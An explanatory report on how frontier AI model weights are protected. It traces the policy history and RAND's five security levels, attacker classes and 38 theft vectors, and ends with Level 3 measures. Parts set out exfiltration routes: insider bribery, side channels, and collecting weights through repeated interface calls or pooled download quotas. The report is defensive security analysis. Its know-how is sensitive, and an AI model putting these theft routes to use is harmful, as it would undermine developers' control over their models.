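# Security levels for frontier AI model weights and the gap to the protection they need

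## Why model weights are guarded, and how the question reached policy

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. The network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps, and each weight sets how strongly one value influences the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good enough, and the developer then saves the weights to a file. Everything the finished model can do, whether writing software or explaining a chemical reaction, comes from passing an input through those numbers. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, the file can reach terabytes.

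Anyone who copies a model's weights, which security specialists call exfiltration, can run the model without the developer's permission or oversight. How well the weights need guarding, and against whom, became a public policy question in 2023. The best-known answers set out graded levels of protection, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the intelligence services of the most capable states.

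### What a thief gains, and still needs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. (RAND converts this to $0.0065 per word, but it must mean per thousand words, since three words make about four tokens.) A thief could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens with GPT-4 before spending as much as it cost to train. These are 2024 prices, but they would have to change enormously to alter the comparison.

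A thief who has the weights file no longer needs the training data, the training cluster or the developer's engineers. The thief still needs hardware for inference, which is the running of a trained model, and the architecture, which is the structure of layers and connections that the developer fixes before training starts. RAND's researchers doubt that either requirement would delay a serious thief. Computing power for inference is cheap compared with a training run, and the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights. A thief might even infer the architecture from the layout of the file.

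RAND's first reason for singling out weights is that only they combine the results of the computing power, data and algorithmic know-how that go into a training run. An attacker without the weights would have to assemble all three again to reproduce the model.

RAND also focuses on weights because defenders have a decent chance of protecting them. An engineer can memorise an architecture but not a terabyte of weights, and moving a terabyte over a connection limited to one megabit per second takes about 93 days. Fewer people need direct access to the weights, too. Many researchers and engineers have to know the details of the architecture, but most work with weights consists of sending inputs and receiving outputs, which a narrow interface can allow without letting anyone read the whole file. Training data are a poor focus for defence because much of the material comes from public sources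 or commercial sellers.

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to research know-how and found that, unlike model weights, it has no single digital object to secure. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal an insight. The study also points to a limit on the value of a stolen weight file, which captures one model. A thief cannot learn from that file alone how to train the next one.

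A model's large file size offers only limited protection. Commercial developers can't keep the file locked away offline, because customers expect to use the model online at any hour. Even a terabyte-sized file doesn't hinder distillation, in which an attacker imitates a model by training another model on its answers, without access to the file. RAND lists distillation among the routes to theft.

### Three motives

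People want model weights guarded for different reasons, and the reason determines which attacker to plan for and how much protection is enough.

The oldest reason to guard model weights is commercial. A developer that has paid for a training run loses much of its advantage if a competitor can run the same model. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments by AI companies, including one to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business". If commercial loss were the only concern, a company could base its security budget on its own expected losses, and outsiders would have little standing to object.

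Losing control of the weights also makes misuse harder to prevent. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts, but it can do none of this when someone else runs a copy. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, but whoever holds them could undo that with further training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore combines filters on the model's inputs and outputs with security for the weights in its report on ASL-3, one of its own safety tiers, because the filters would achieve little if the weights got out.

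It is uncertain how much harm the theft of model weights would cause. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. That is weaker than a finding that the models do help, but theft would remove most of the safeguards. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* (late 2023), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said that non-proliferation concerned him more than commercial motives and that he spent almost half his time protecting the file containing the weights.

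Rivalry between states is another reason to guard weights. A government that copies another country's best model gains its capability and reduces that country's lead, even if it never uses the model to hurt anyone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest version of this argument. It claims that once a laboratory is close to automating AI research, its model is more valuable doing research inside the company than serving customers, and a foreign state has every incentive to steal the model or stop its rival from having it. Much of this depends on a forecast about automated research, for which the paper relies on the developers' own predictions.

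Most of the damage from misuse and state rivalry falls on people outside the company. RAND openly argues that this is why outsiders should have a say, since one security team's private view of the threat can have consequences far beyond its employer.

A well-known objection is that capable models are already free to download. William Falcon, the chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks. VentureBeat also quoted a Stanford policy brief that found "quite limited" evidence that open models add risk beyond that posed by closed models and older technology. Clinton himself agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the dangers that most concerned him.

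RAND accepts that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it, and it leaves such models out of its framework. It asks only that developers weigh the risks before they publish. The case for guarding a closed model, at least where the concern is misuse or state rivalry, therefore seems about as strong as that model's lead over the best one that anybody can download. That lead can shrink quickly. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026), Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide, and any company with servers can run these models and offer them to customers.

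### Some security vocabulary

Attackers get to weights through software or people. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed, so defenders have had no days to prepare. Installing updates promptly fixes only known flaws, so it doesn't protect against zero-days.

An *insider* is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who abuses it or is bribed or coerced. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two recent cases. In January 2026, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, and prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room that September. Neither case, as Mint reports it, involved weights,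 but both illustrate the kind of access that insiders have.

*Encryption at rest* scrambles the stored file, so a copy is useless without the key. *Encryption in transit* does the same for data moving between machines. Both depend on keeping the keys safe, and neither protects the weights while they are in use, because a chip ordinarily has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them.

An *air gap* is the absence of any connection between a protected network and outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues would put a developer's whole research network behind one, while allowing encrypted links between the developer's own sites. An air gap does not guarantee protection, however, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes attackers can take.

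*Multi-party authorization* means that no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. In the version it describes, no employee has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a colleague for it, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time. One bribed employee or stolen password should then not be enough to get in.

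### From voluntary pledges to draft standards

Weight security entered American policy on July 21, 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to limit access to people whose jobs required it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". These promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and they set no external standard. Each company was to match its insider detection to the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets, and the White House text does not specify which attackers the weights should withstand.

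Four days later, on July 25, Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security*, which went considerably further. It called for security far beyond normal commercial practice and suggested that governments could begin by writing multi-party authorization and secure development standards into their purchasing rules. In August, RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023) cited the leak of a Meta model earlier that year as proof that the danger was real. Eight more companies joined the commitments on September 12, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

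An executive order followed in October 2023. One clause, quoted by VentureBeat, required developers of certain powerful models to report to the federal government who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and digital security protected them. The clause set no minimum standard for that security.

RAND's interim report came out in the same year and identified about 40 ways to get at weights. Sella Nevo, a co-author, told VentureBeat that he was not worried about the models of the day. But he thought it plausible that models would have "significant national security importance" within two years, and he did not think the industry was on course to protect them by then. The safeguards that companies added in 2025 suggest that his guess about the models' importance was reasonable.

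The final report appeared in May 2024. RAND's team had interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. The report's list of attack routes now had 38 entries, and its main addition was a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. RAND was responding to a practical gap in some developers' commitments. These developers had already promised stronger security for more dangerous models, often by naming the kind of attacker to be kept out, but had not set out concrete plans for the measures this would take. A company and a government official could therefore both say "secure against states" and mean quite different things.

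Concern about theft by states predates 2024. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written about the 2023 pledges, reports that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and the cyberspace ambassador Nathaniel Fick had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The government had already given the laboratories security briefings. Yet RAND remarked in 2024 that discussions about commercial companies often left out high-priority state operations.

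By January 2025 the argument had reached the president. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) justified building data centres at home partly as a way to "prevent adversaries from accessing powerful systems". Insurance Journal (2025) quoted the White House official Tarun Chhabra on the need to train and store the most powerful models securely in the United States. Location is only a small part of security, because a domestic site keeps the machines out of a foreign government's jurisdiction but does not stop network intrusions or bribed employees.

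The argument that states would try to steal model weights rested mostly on indirect evidence. RAND relied on the general record of state hacking, including breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, and on experts who said that most advanced state operations never become public. This is a fair reason to expect attempts to steal weights, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen.

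The concern survived a change of government. President Trump repealed the 2023 order on the first day of his second term, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan also recommends new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to the Security Industry Association's *What the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan Means for the Security Industry* (2025). GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* adds that these centres must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is about as demanding as a target can be, but GovCIO says the centres are for military and intelligence use, which leaves open how commercial developers should protect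 their own weights.

More technical documents appeared in 2026. In August 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, had released a concept paper for overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists weights among the components to protect and includes a planned overlay for AI developers, but the outline NIST issued in January 2026 dealt with predictive AI. In March the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier that works with security engineers from the frontier laboratories, published the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which is aimed at RAND's highest security level. The Cloud Security Alliance published its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) in June. Also in June, Anthropic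 (2026) proposed a legal framework that would class both the exfiltration of a covered model's weights and a loss of control that causes death or injury as critical safety incidents.

These are drafts, guidance and proposals, which developers are free to ignore. Congress has so far also taken a voluntary approach. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill, introduced on October 22, 2026, that would have NIST and industry write voluntary standards for protecting models from foreign exploitation. The bill mainly targets distillation, which does not require access to the weights file.

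## How RAND derives five security levels from attackers and routes of theft

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) derived five security levels in four steps. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed the routes by which someone might get to the weights, scored how feasible each route is for each class, and then decided which protective measures belong at each level. An error in an early step carries through to the levels.

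RAND's analysis rests mostly on expert opinion. Besides the company staff and government specialists mentioned earlier, the 32 interviewees included six information security specialists from industry, four independent experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31.) RAND's team also read academic papers, security companies' reports, official documents and press coverage, mainly to find real cases that supported the claims.

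To get the scores, the team asked experts for estimates, showed them tentative figures to correct, and then held workshops where they could argue with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 routes, so some of the 190 scores, one for each route and class of attacker, may reflect the views of only a few people. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the published figures a "center of mass" of opinion rather than strict averages. The team disregarded an expert's view when documented cases contradicted it, for instance when someone thought a class of attacker couldn't do something it had already done.

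### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several. A skilled hacker group that attacks targets at random counts as OC1 or OC2, and the same group concentrating on one company may count as OC3. Nevo and colleagues define the classes by the resources behind an operation:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
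|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access and much less of everything else |
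| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the means to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

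RAND offers the titles only as intuitive examples, and the resources take precedence over them. Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it, and the boundaries between classes are thresholds on a continuum.

An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year. That is $100,000 per person, which would cover little more than wages, so most of the operation's advantage over a rich criminal gang comes from what the state already owned. RAND similarly notes that a way of taking over the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has a stock of such flaws can reuse one for far less.

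According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. The report cites press reports, based on leaked documents, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by the director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Neither figure counts OC4 operations as the report defines them, but together they suggest that 100 a year is a reasonable guess.

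OC3 is the least natural class because it combines two attackers with little in common, a disgruntled researcher with access to the weights and a ransomware gang. RAND groups them because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment. The defences overlap only in part, so Level 3 has to include the measures against both.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine groups

An attack vector is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights. RAND's team listed a vector if it found evidence of a successful attack on a real system. It also listed vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, including several that apply only to AI. Finally, it included a few advanced methods of state attackers that several experts vouched for, although there was no public evidence of them. Readers have to take those few on trust, though the team supplied similar public cases.

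MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI systems. Both influenced RAND's list, but RAND made its own to focus on the theft of weights and to spare readers outside the security industry from learning another vocabulary. The list omits the poisoning of training data, for example, because that is less likely to be part of a theft. It also covers attacks that don't go through computers, such as bribery, burglary and invasion. A company that plans its defence around ATT&CK has to translate between the two lists.

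Four of the nine groups concern ordinary computer security. Running unauthorized code means making a machine carry out an attacker's commands, usually through a software flaw. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started that way, through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Attackers can also compromise existing credentials and log in as somebody else. In 2012 hackers stole Dropbox users' credentials using an employee's reused password, which had leaked from LinkedIn.

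A more ambitious attacker undermines the access control system so that it accepts false credentials. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, which issued certificates confirming websites' identities, created false ones and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. An attacker may also bypass the main security system through a forgotten copy of the weights or a mistaken setting. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token gave more permission than intended. A leak that large could include all of a frontier model's weights.

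The AI-specific vectors include flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with that software, and copying a model through its answers. RAND found few real cases because the field is young, and warns against taking comfort from the small number. One case involves Ray, a software framework that many leading AI companies use, whose flaws let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

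RAND's group "nontrivial access to data or networks" covers wiretaps, connections across air gaps, and side-channel attacks, which read sounds, radio signals or power use from equipment. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, and suspected state involvement in all of them. Unauthorized physical access is the largest group, with seven vectors ranging from a USB stick left in a car park to a military takeover. Thieves at a Chicago data centre incapacitated the guard and stole servers in the fourth break-in there in two years.

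In a supply chain attack, the intruder gets in through something the company buys or borrows. The compromise of the software supplier SolarWinds affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Finally, human intelligence means working through people. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND thinks people underestimate this group of attacks because they picture a foreign agent making an open offer. But a recruiter can hide who is asking and adapt the story to the employee's existing beliefs, such as that AI is advancing too fast or that the company should be more open.

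### Why one strong defence does not make up for a weak one

Vectors from different groups can often be independent paths to the weights. Even if a developer updates every server promptly, an employee with permission to read the weights can still steal them. RAND gives the example of a system with comprehensive security when a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that eight of the nine groups each give attackers a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights in some period, and the ninth gives them a 50 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of theft is 1 − (0.99⁸ × 0.5), or about 54 percent. Eliminating the risk from the first eight groups would lower it only to 50 percent, while cutting the ninth group's risk from 50 to 10 percent would lower it to about 17 percent.

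Complete attack paths are independent of one another, but attackers usually combine vectors within one operation, and a defender who blocks one of them may stop the whole attempt. RAND cites press reports that Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, involved front companies, attacks on five suppliers, a mechanic who allegedly plugged in a USB device, and at least four zero-days. These methods fall into at least three of the nine groups of vectors. Such combined attacks are also a reason to have several layers of defence, since an attacker who beats one still has to beat the next.

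### What a score means

Nevo and colleagues gave every vector a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means the attacker has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each higher score covers the next 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means a chance of more than 80 percent.

The figure is the chance that a single operation succeeds against one arbitrary target. RAND told its experts to imagine an average technology company with widely available security products, roughly what the Level 1 list requires. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the imagined company has that defence. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. Taking over a random office device with no useful permissions therefore doesn't count.

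The estimate also covers whether the attacker would be willing to act. RAND considers a military takeover of a building "not too difficult" for a state, but very costly and likely to provoke retaliation. This is presumably why a takeover scores only 2 even at OC5.

These conditions matter for reading the scores, some of which seem to contradict the levels. Level 1 is supposed to stop amateurs, yet Nevo and colleagues give amateurs a 3, a chance of 40 to 60 percent, on three vectors against a company with roughly Level 1 security: software that nobody has updated, tricking employees, and carelessly exposed passwords. The scores are consistent with the level because an amateur who manages one step will usually fail at the next. No score is therefore the probability of losing the weights. The table also has no second set of scores for a company that has adopted the measures of a higher level.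 Whether those measures would stop a crime syndicate remains the experts' judgement, informed by the scores but not calculated from them.

A prominent AI company should also expect more than one attempt. RAND notes that the odds of success rise with the number of operations but does not calculate by how much. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a vector with a score of 2, assuming a 30 percent chance per attempt (the middle of the band), the chance of at least one success is 66 percent over three attempts and 83 percent over five.

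Repeated attempts can make success likely even at a score of 1. At 10 percent per attempt, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and twenty give 88 percent. At 1 percent per attempt, which also scores 1, twenty attempts give only 18 percent. The bottom band is therefore too wide to distinguish a real danger from a negligible one. This matters most for amateurs, who are presumably the most numerous attackers.

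The formula probably overstates the danger somewhat, because attempts on the same company are not independent. If the company has no forgotten copy of the weights, for example, every search for one will fail. But attackers who learn from their failures would be more likely to succeed on later attempts.

RAND suspects that the scores may be too low, partly because so few advanced state attacks become public. The analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and a company has a harder problem if its own government spies on it at home. The scores describe conditions in mid-2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, password cracking, and tricking employees.

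### From scores to levels

RAND assigns each measure to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the vector that the measure counters.

In what Nevo and colleagues call organizational leverage attacks, an adversary gains a financial or legal hold over a company, perhaps through an innocent-looking investment, and later uses it to obtain access. These attacks score 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. The first score above 1 is at OC4, so the countermeasure belongs at Level 4, and RAND's list for that level is the first to include vetting investors. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so its countermeasure, a programme against insider threats, first appears at Level 3. A company that aims for Level 3 therefore has to watch for employees who might sell access, but RAND's list does not require it to vet its investors.

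Under this rule, raising a vector's score from 1 to 2 can move a measure to another level, but raising it from 2 to 5 cannot. Side-channel attacks are a borderline case, scoring 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, so basic protection against them starts at Level 4. The experts disagreed about these attacks more than about most vectors, and RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment, well within a criminal syndicate's budget, to recover decryption keys from outside a room. If the experts had settled on a 2 for OC3, basic protection would have started at Level 3.

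RAND applied the rule with some judgment. Direct physical access to servers scores only 1 for OC2, so under the rule guards should first appear at Level 3, but Level 2 already requires guarded data centres. A company that rents space from a standard cloud provider gets the guards anyway. Other measures are not tied to a single vector. For example, the number of independent security layers grows from two at Level 3 to eight at Level 5. The team settled such matters through repeated rounds of consultation and looked for compromises where experts disagreed.

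The levels that result are cumulative, each including everything required below it. The goals in this table are in the words of Nevo and colleagues, and the counts come from adding up their scores for the matching class of attacker:

| Level | A system that ... | Vectors scoring above 1 | Vectors scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | 10 | 0 |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | 15 | 0 |
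| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | 29 | 2 |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 37 | 9 |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top such institutions | 38 | 20 |

The number of vectors to cover nearly doubles between Level 2 and Level 3, when insiders and organised crime are added. Between Level 4 and Level 5 it grows by only one, a military takeover, which no company could be expected to repel, so the assignment rule alone adds almost nothing to Level 5. Level 5 attackers are better at using the routes already open to Level 4 attackers, and the number of vectors with a better than 80 percent chance of success rises from nine to twenty. The demands of Level 5 must therefore come mainly from the experts' views on how much stronger the same defences have to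 be, and those views diverged most at the top levels.

In the goals for Levels 1 to 4, Nevo and colleagues predict that the system will likely hold. For Level 5, they say only that someone could plausibly claim it will, and that claim could be wrong. They attach no probability to "likely", and "most" covers a wide range. A system that stops 90 percent of standard state operations stops most of them, but if ten such operations were aimed at it in a year, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 65 percent chance that at least one would succeed.

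Each security level is a goal. RAND pairs it with a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimates is the minimum needed to reach that goal. A company may reach the goal by other means, or implement every measure on the list and still fall short because it did so poorly. RAND therefore does not offer its benchmarks as a standard or a compliance scheme.

RAND uses fixed levels because companies left to set their own requirements can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker, which becomes a problem when outsiders bear the harm. General guides such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepts that this suits a company whose failures hurt mainly itself. It also concedes that a company given a prescribed list may follow it and overlook weaknesses specific to its own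 systems.

### Routes that matter only against states

RAND highlights eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The scores of Nevo and colleagues actually show nine. Eight of them rise above 1 at OC4, and the military takeover does so only at OC5. (The report's summary speaks of "about a dozen".) All nine score 1 for every class up to OC3:

| Vector | OC4 | OC5 |
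|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoors in security products or standards | 2 | 2 |
| Extracting weights through a model's answers | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |
| Placing trained candidates in jobs at the company | 3 | 5 |
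| Financial or legal leverage over the company | 3 | 5 |

Most of these require preparation that is worthwhile only across many operations. A state can train agents years before it chooses a target, because laboratories look for much the same qualities in the people they hire. RAND thinks that probably only large organisations with many physical operations develop the expertise to break into tamper-resistant hardware. Putting a backdoor in a widely used product requires influence over the product or the standard it follows, which a few states and some large technology companies have.

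An armed break-in, by contrast, requires more nerve than preparation. RAND's one real example is the robbery in Chicago, and nothing suggests that a state was behind it. "Infeasible" is therefore too strong for a score of 1, which allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. The label means that a company defending against criminals can reasonably spend its money elsewhere first.

These vectors are new problems for a company moving from Level 3 to Level 4. It may have excellent software security but never have asked who trained its job applicants or where an investor's money comes from. RAND suspects that many companies have not considered these vectors at all.

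### The same attackers, a different target

The scores depend on the asset as well as the attacker. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the method to research know-how, keeping the five classes of attacker and identifying 44 vectors, again in nine groups. Their participants rated threats from human intelligence as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. In the 2024 scores for weights, all five human intelligence vectors score 1 for both OC1 and OC2. The difference makes sense because an amateur may overhear a researcher explaining an idea but is unlikely to persuade one to carry out terabytes of data.

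Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the 2024 levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and their own levels insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). A developer that wants to protect its know-how first needs a suitable WSL, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and then adds further measures. The two targets need not match. For example, a developer that thinks its weights are in greater danger than its ideas could reasonably aim for WSL4 and stay at ISL2.

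## Levels 1 to 3: protection against criminals and insiders

Level 1 is roughly what a careful company gets by renting from an ordinary cloud provider and turning on its built-in security features. RAND's list includes encrypting the weights, limiting access to relevant groups of employees, and recording which account opened the weights and when. Logging in to anything sensitive requires a second proof of identity, usually a text message or an authentication app. The cloud provider supplies the guards and locked doors. The security team may be a single person, who has to look for flaws in the system at least once a year.

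At Level 1, RAND advises companies to buy standard security products rather than develop their own, since home-made tools are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. These measures should stop hobbyists and more experienced hackers who send the same attack to thousands of addresses. But Level 1 relies on employees to keep sensitive files on company systems. It also allows some copies of the weights outside the cloud provider's data centres, so a company could meet Level 1 with a copy on an engineer's laptop.

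### Level 2: no blind spots

Level 2 consists mostly of well-known good practice, applied to every machine and account. The attacker is a capable professional who has weeks to spend but no special interest in the company. Such an attacker will presumably take the easiest way in, and one forgotten server may be enough to provide it.

The weights are now stored only on servers, under stronger encryption. A key management system stores the decryption keys in protected form to keep them out of readable files. Anyone accessing the weights, or code that can reach them, must use a physical security key, and use it again after a short pause (RAND suggests 60 seconds). The system records every such action in a log that nobody can edit.

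RAND is less clear about copies. Its overview of Level 2 calls for keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. The detailed list is looser and allows for untracked copies that researchers may have made on other internal servers, provided that each copy meets the same security rules. The company must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. The stricter reading seems better, because a company that doesn't know where its copies are will struggle to show that they all comply.

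Level 2 also requires security testing. An accredited outside firm has to try to break in before the company treats the system as secure, and the company runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who report flaws. The security team also sends employees fake phishing emails and trains those who fall for them.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for Levels 1 and 2, and many thought that plenty of organisations, not only AI developers, had already adopted a good part of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about the lower levels of their scale for research know-how, which mostly extend controls that large companies already use.

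### What Level 2 leaves open

RAND excludes insiders from the threat model for Level 2, while calling them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The Level 2 measures restrict access to relevant employees, but these can include the full development team. If someone bribes an engineer on that team, encryption won't stop her, because the system decrypts the weights for people with her permissions. Requiring a security key won't stop her either, because she has her own. The log will record what she did, which may help the police but won't recover the weights.

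An outsider who takes over the engineer's laptop while she is working can do much of what she can, which is a good reason to deal with insiders and crime syndicates at the same level. Defending against each also costs a similar amount, and RAND notes that measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or control their devices.

The fit is still imperfect, because background checks do little against a gang that never meets an employee, and prompt software updates do little against an engineer with a valid login. RAND's feasibility scores also make the combined attacker look stronger, since each score reflects the member of the class best at that attack. Few real attackers would have both a syndicate's hackers and an employee's access, although a syndicate that bribed an employee would come close.

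### How Level 3 keeps the weights out of reach

At Level 3, the company must assume the attacker has access or abilities it did not expect. The attacker may be an employee, may know of a zero-day vulnerability, or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. RAND mainly recommends shrinking the attack surface, the set of points where someone could try to get in.

The measures below show how RAND's demands grow:

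| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | Mainly a standard cloud provider | Servers only | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines |
| People with access | Relevant groups of employees | Up to the full relevant development team | 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access |
| Deadline for security updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | 2 and 7 days for critical updates |
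| Testing | Yearly internal review | Outside review and break-in test | Continuous testing, plus an elite outside team |
| Security staff | Possibly one person | A qualified team on call at all hours | At least 24 people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger |

Central storage means that training, research and production may each have their own copy of the weights, but an employee can't make another alone. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each further copy of the full weights, for example one for a new data centre.

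The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys can't also run anything less secure. The company can't share those machines with other customers, as is common in the cloud. If it uses a cloud provider, RAND wants it to use a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud. Anyone walking from a public area to the servers has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints.

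The biggest change for researchers is that even authorized users are no longer allowed to read the weights directly. They have to use a permitted interface, which lets them work with the weights but makes the file hard to copy. RAND suggests three kinds of interface, and every copy of the weights must be protected by at least one of them.

The most restrictive kind of interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use of a model, the interface takes in text and returns the model's output. Checking that the code contains no copy command is not enough to certify a function. A function that returns one weight, chosen by its position in the file, looks harmless, but someone who calls it often enough can collect all the weights.

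A second kind of interface lets researchers run any code in a secure environment but limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests keeping the yearly total below 1 percent of the size of the weights. For instance, one server might release 400 kilobytes an hour, which is far more than a researcher reading text on a screen needs. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model.

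RAND's other example figures for this interface are harder to reconcile. It suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a hard limit of 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but 50 working together, or one attacker controlling all their accounts, would need only 20 months. Elsewhere, RAND allows 100 people this kind of access, which would cut the time to 10 months. Even one person's yearly quota of 12 gigabytes exceeds 1 percent of a terabyte. A company would need to enforce the total limit as well as the individual quotas.

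The true margin is even smaller, because a thief can store each weight less precisely, in four bits, and still have a model that works fairly well. Part of a model may also be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than the file when setting limits. On that assumption, 50 full quotas would be enough to remove a one-terabyte model in two months.

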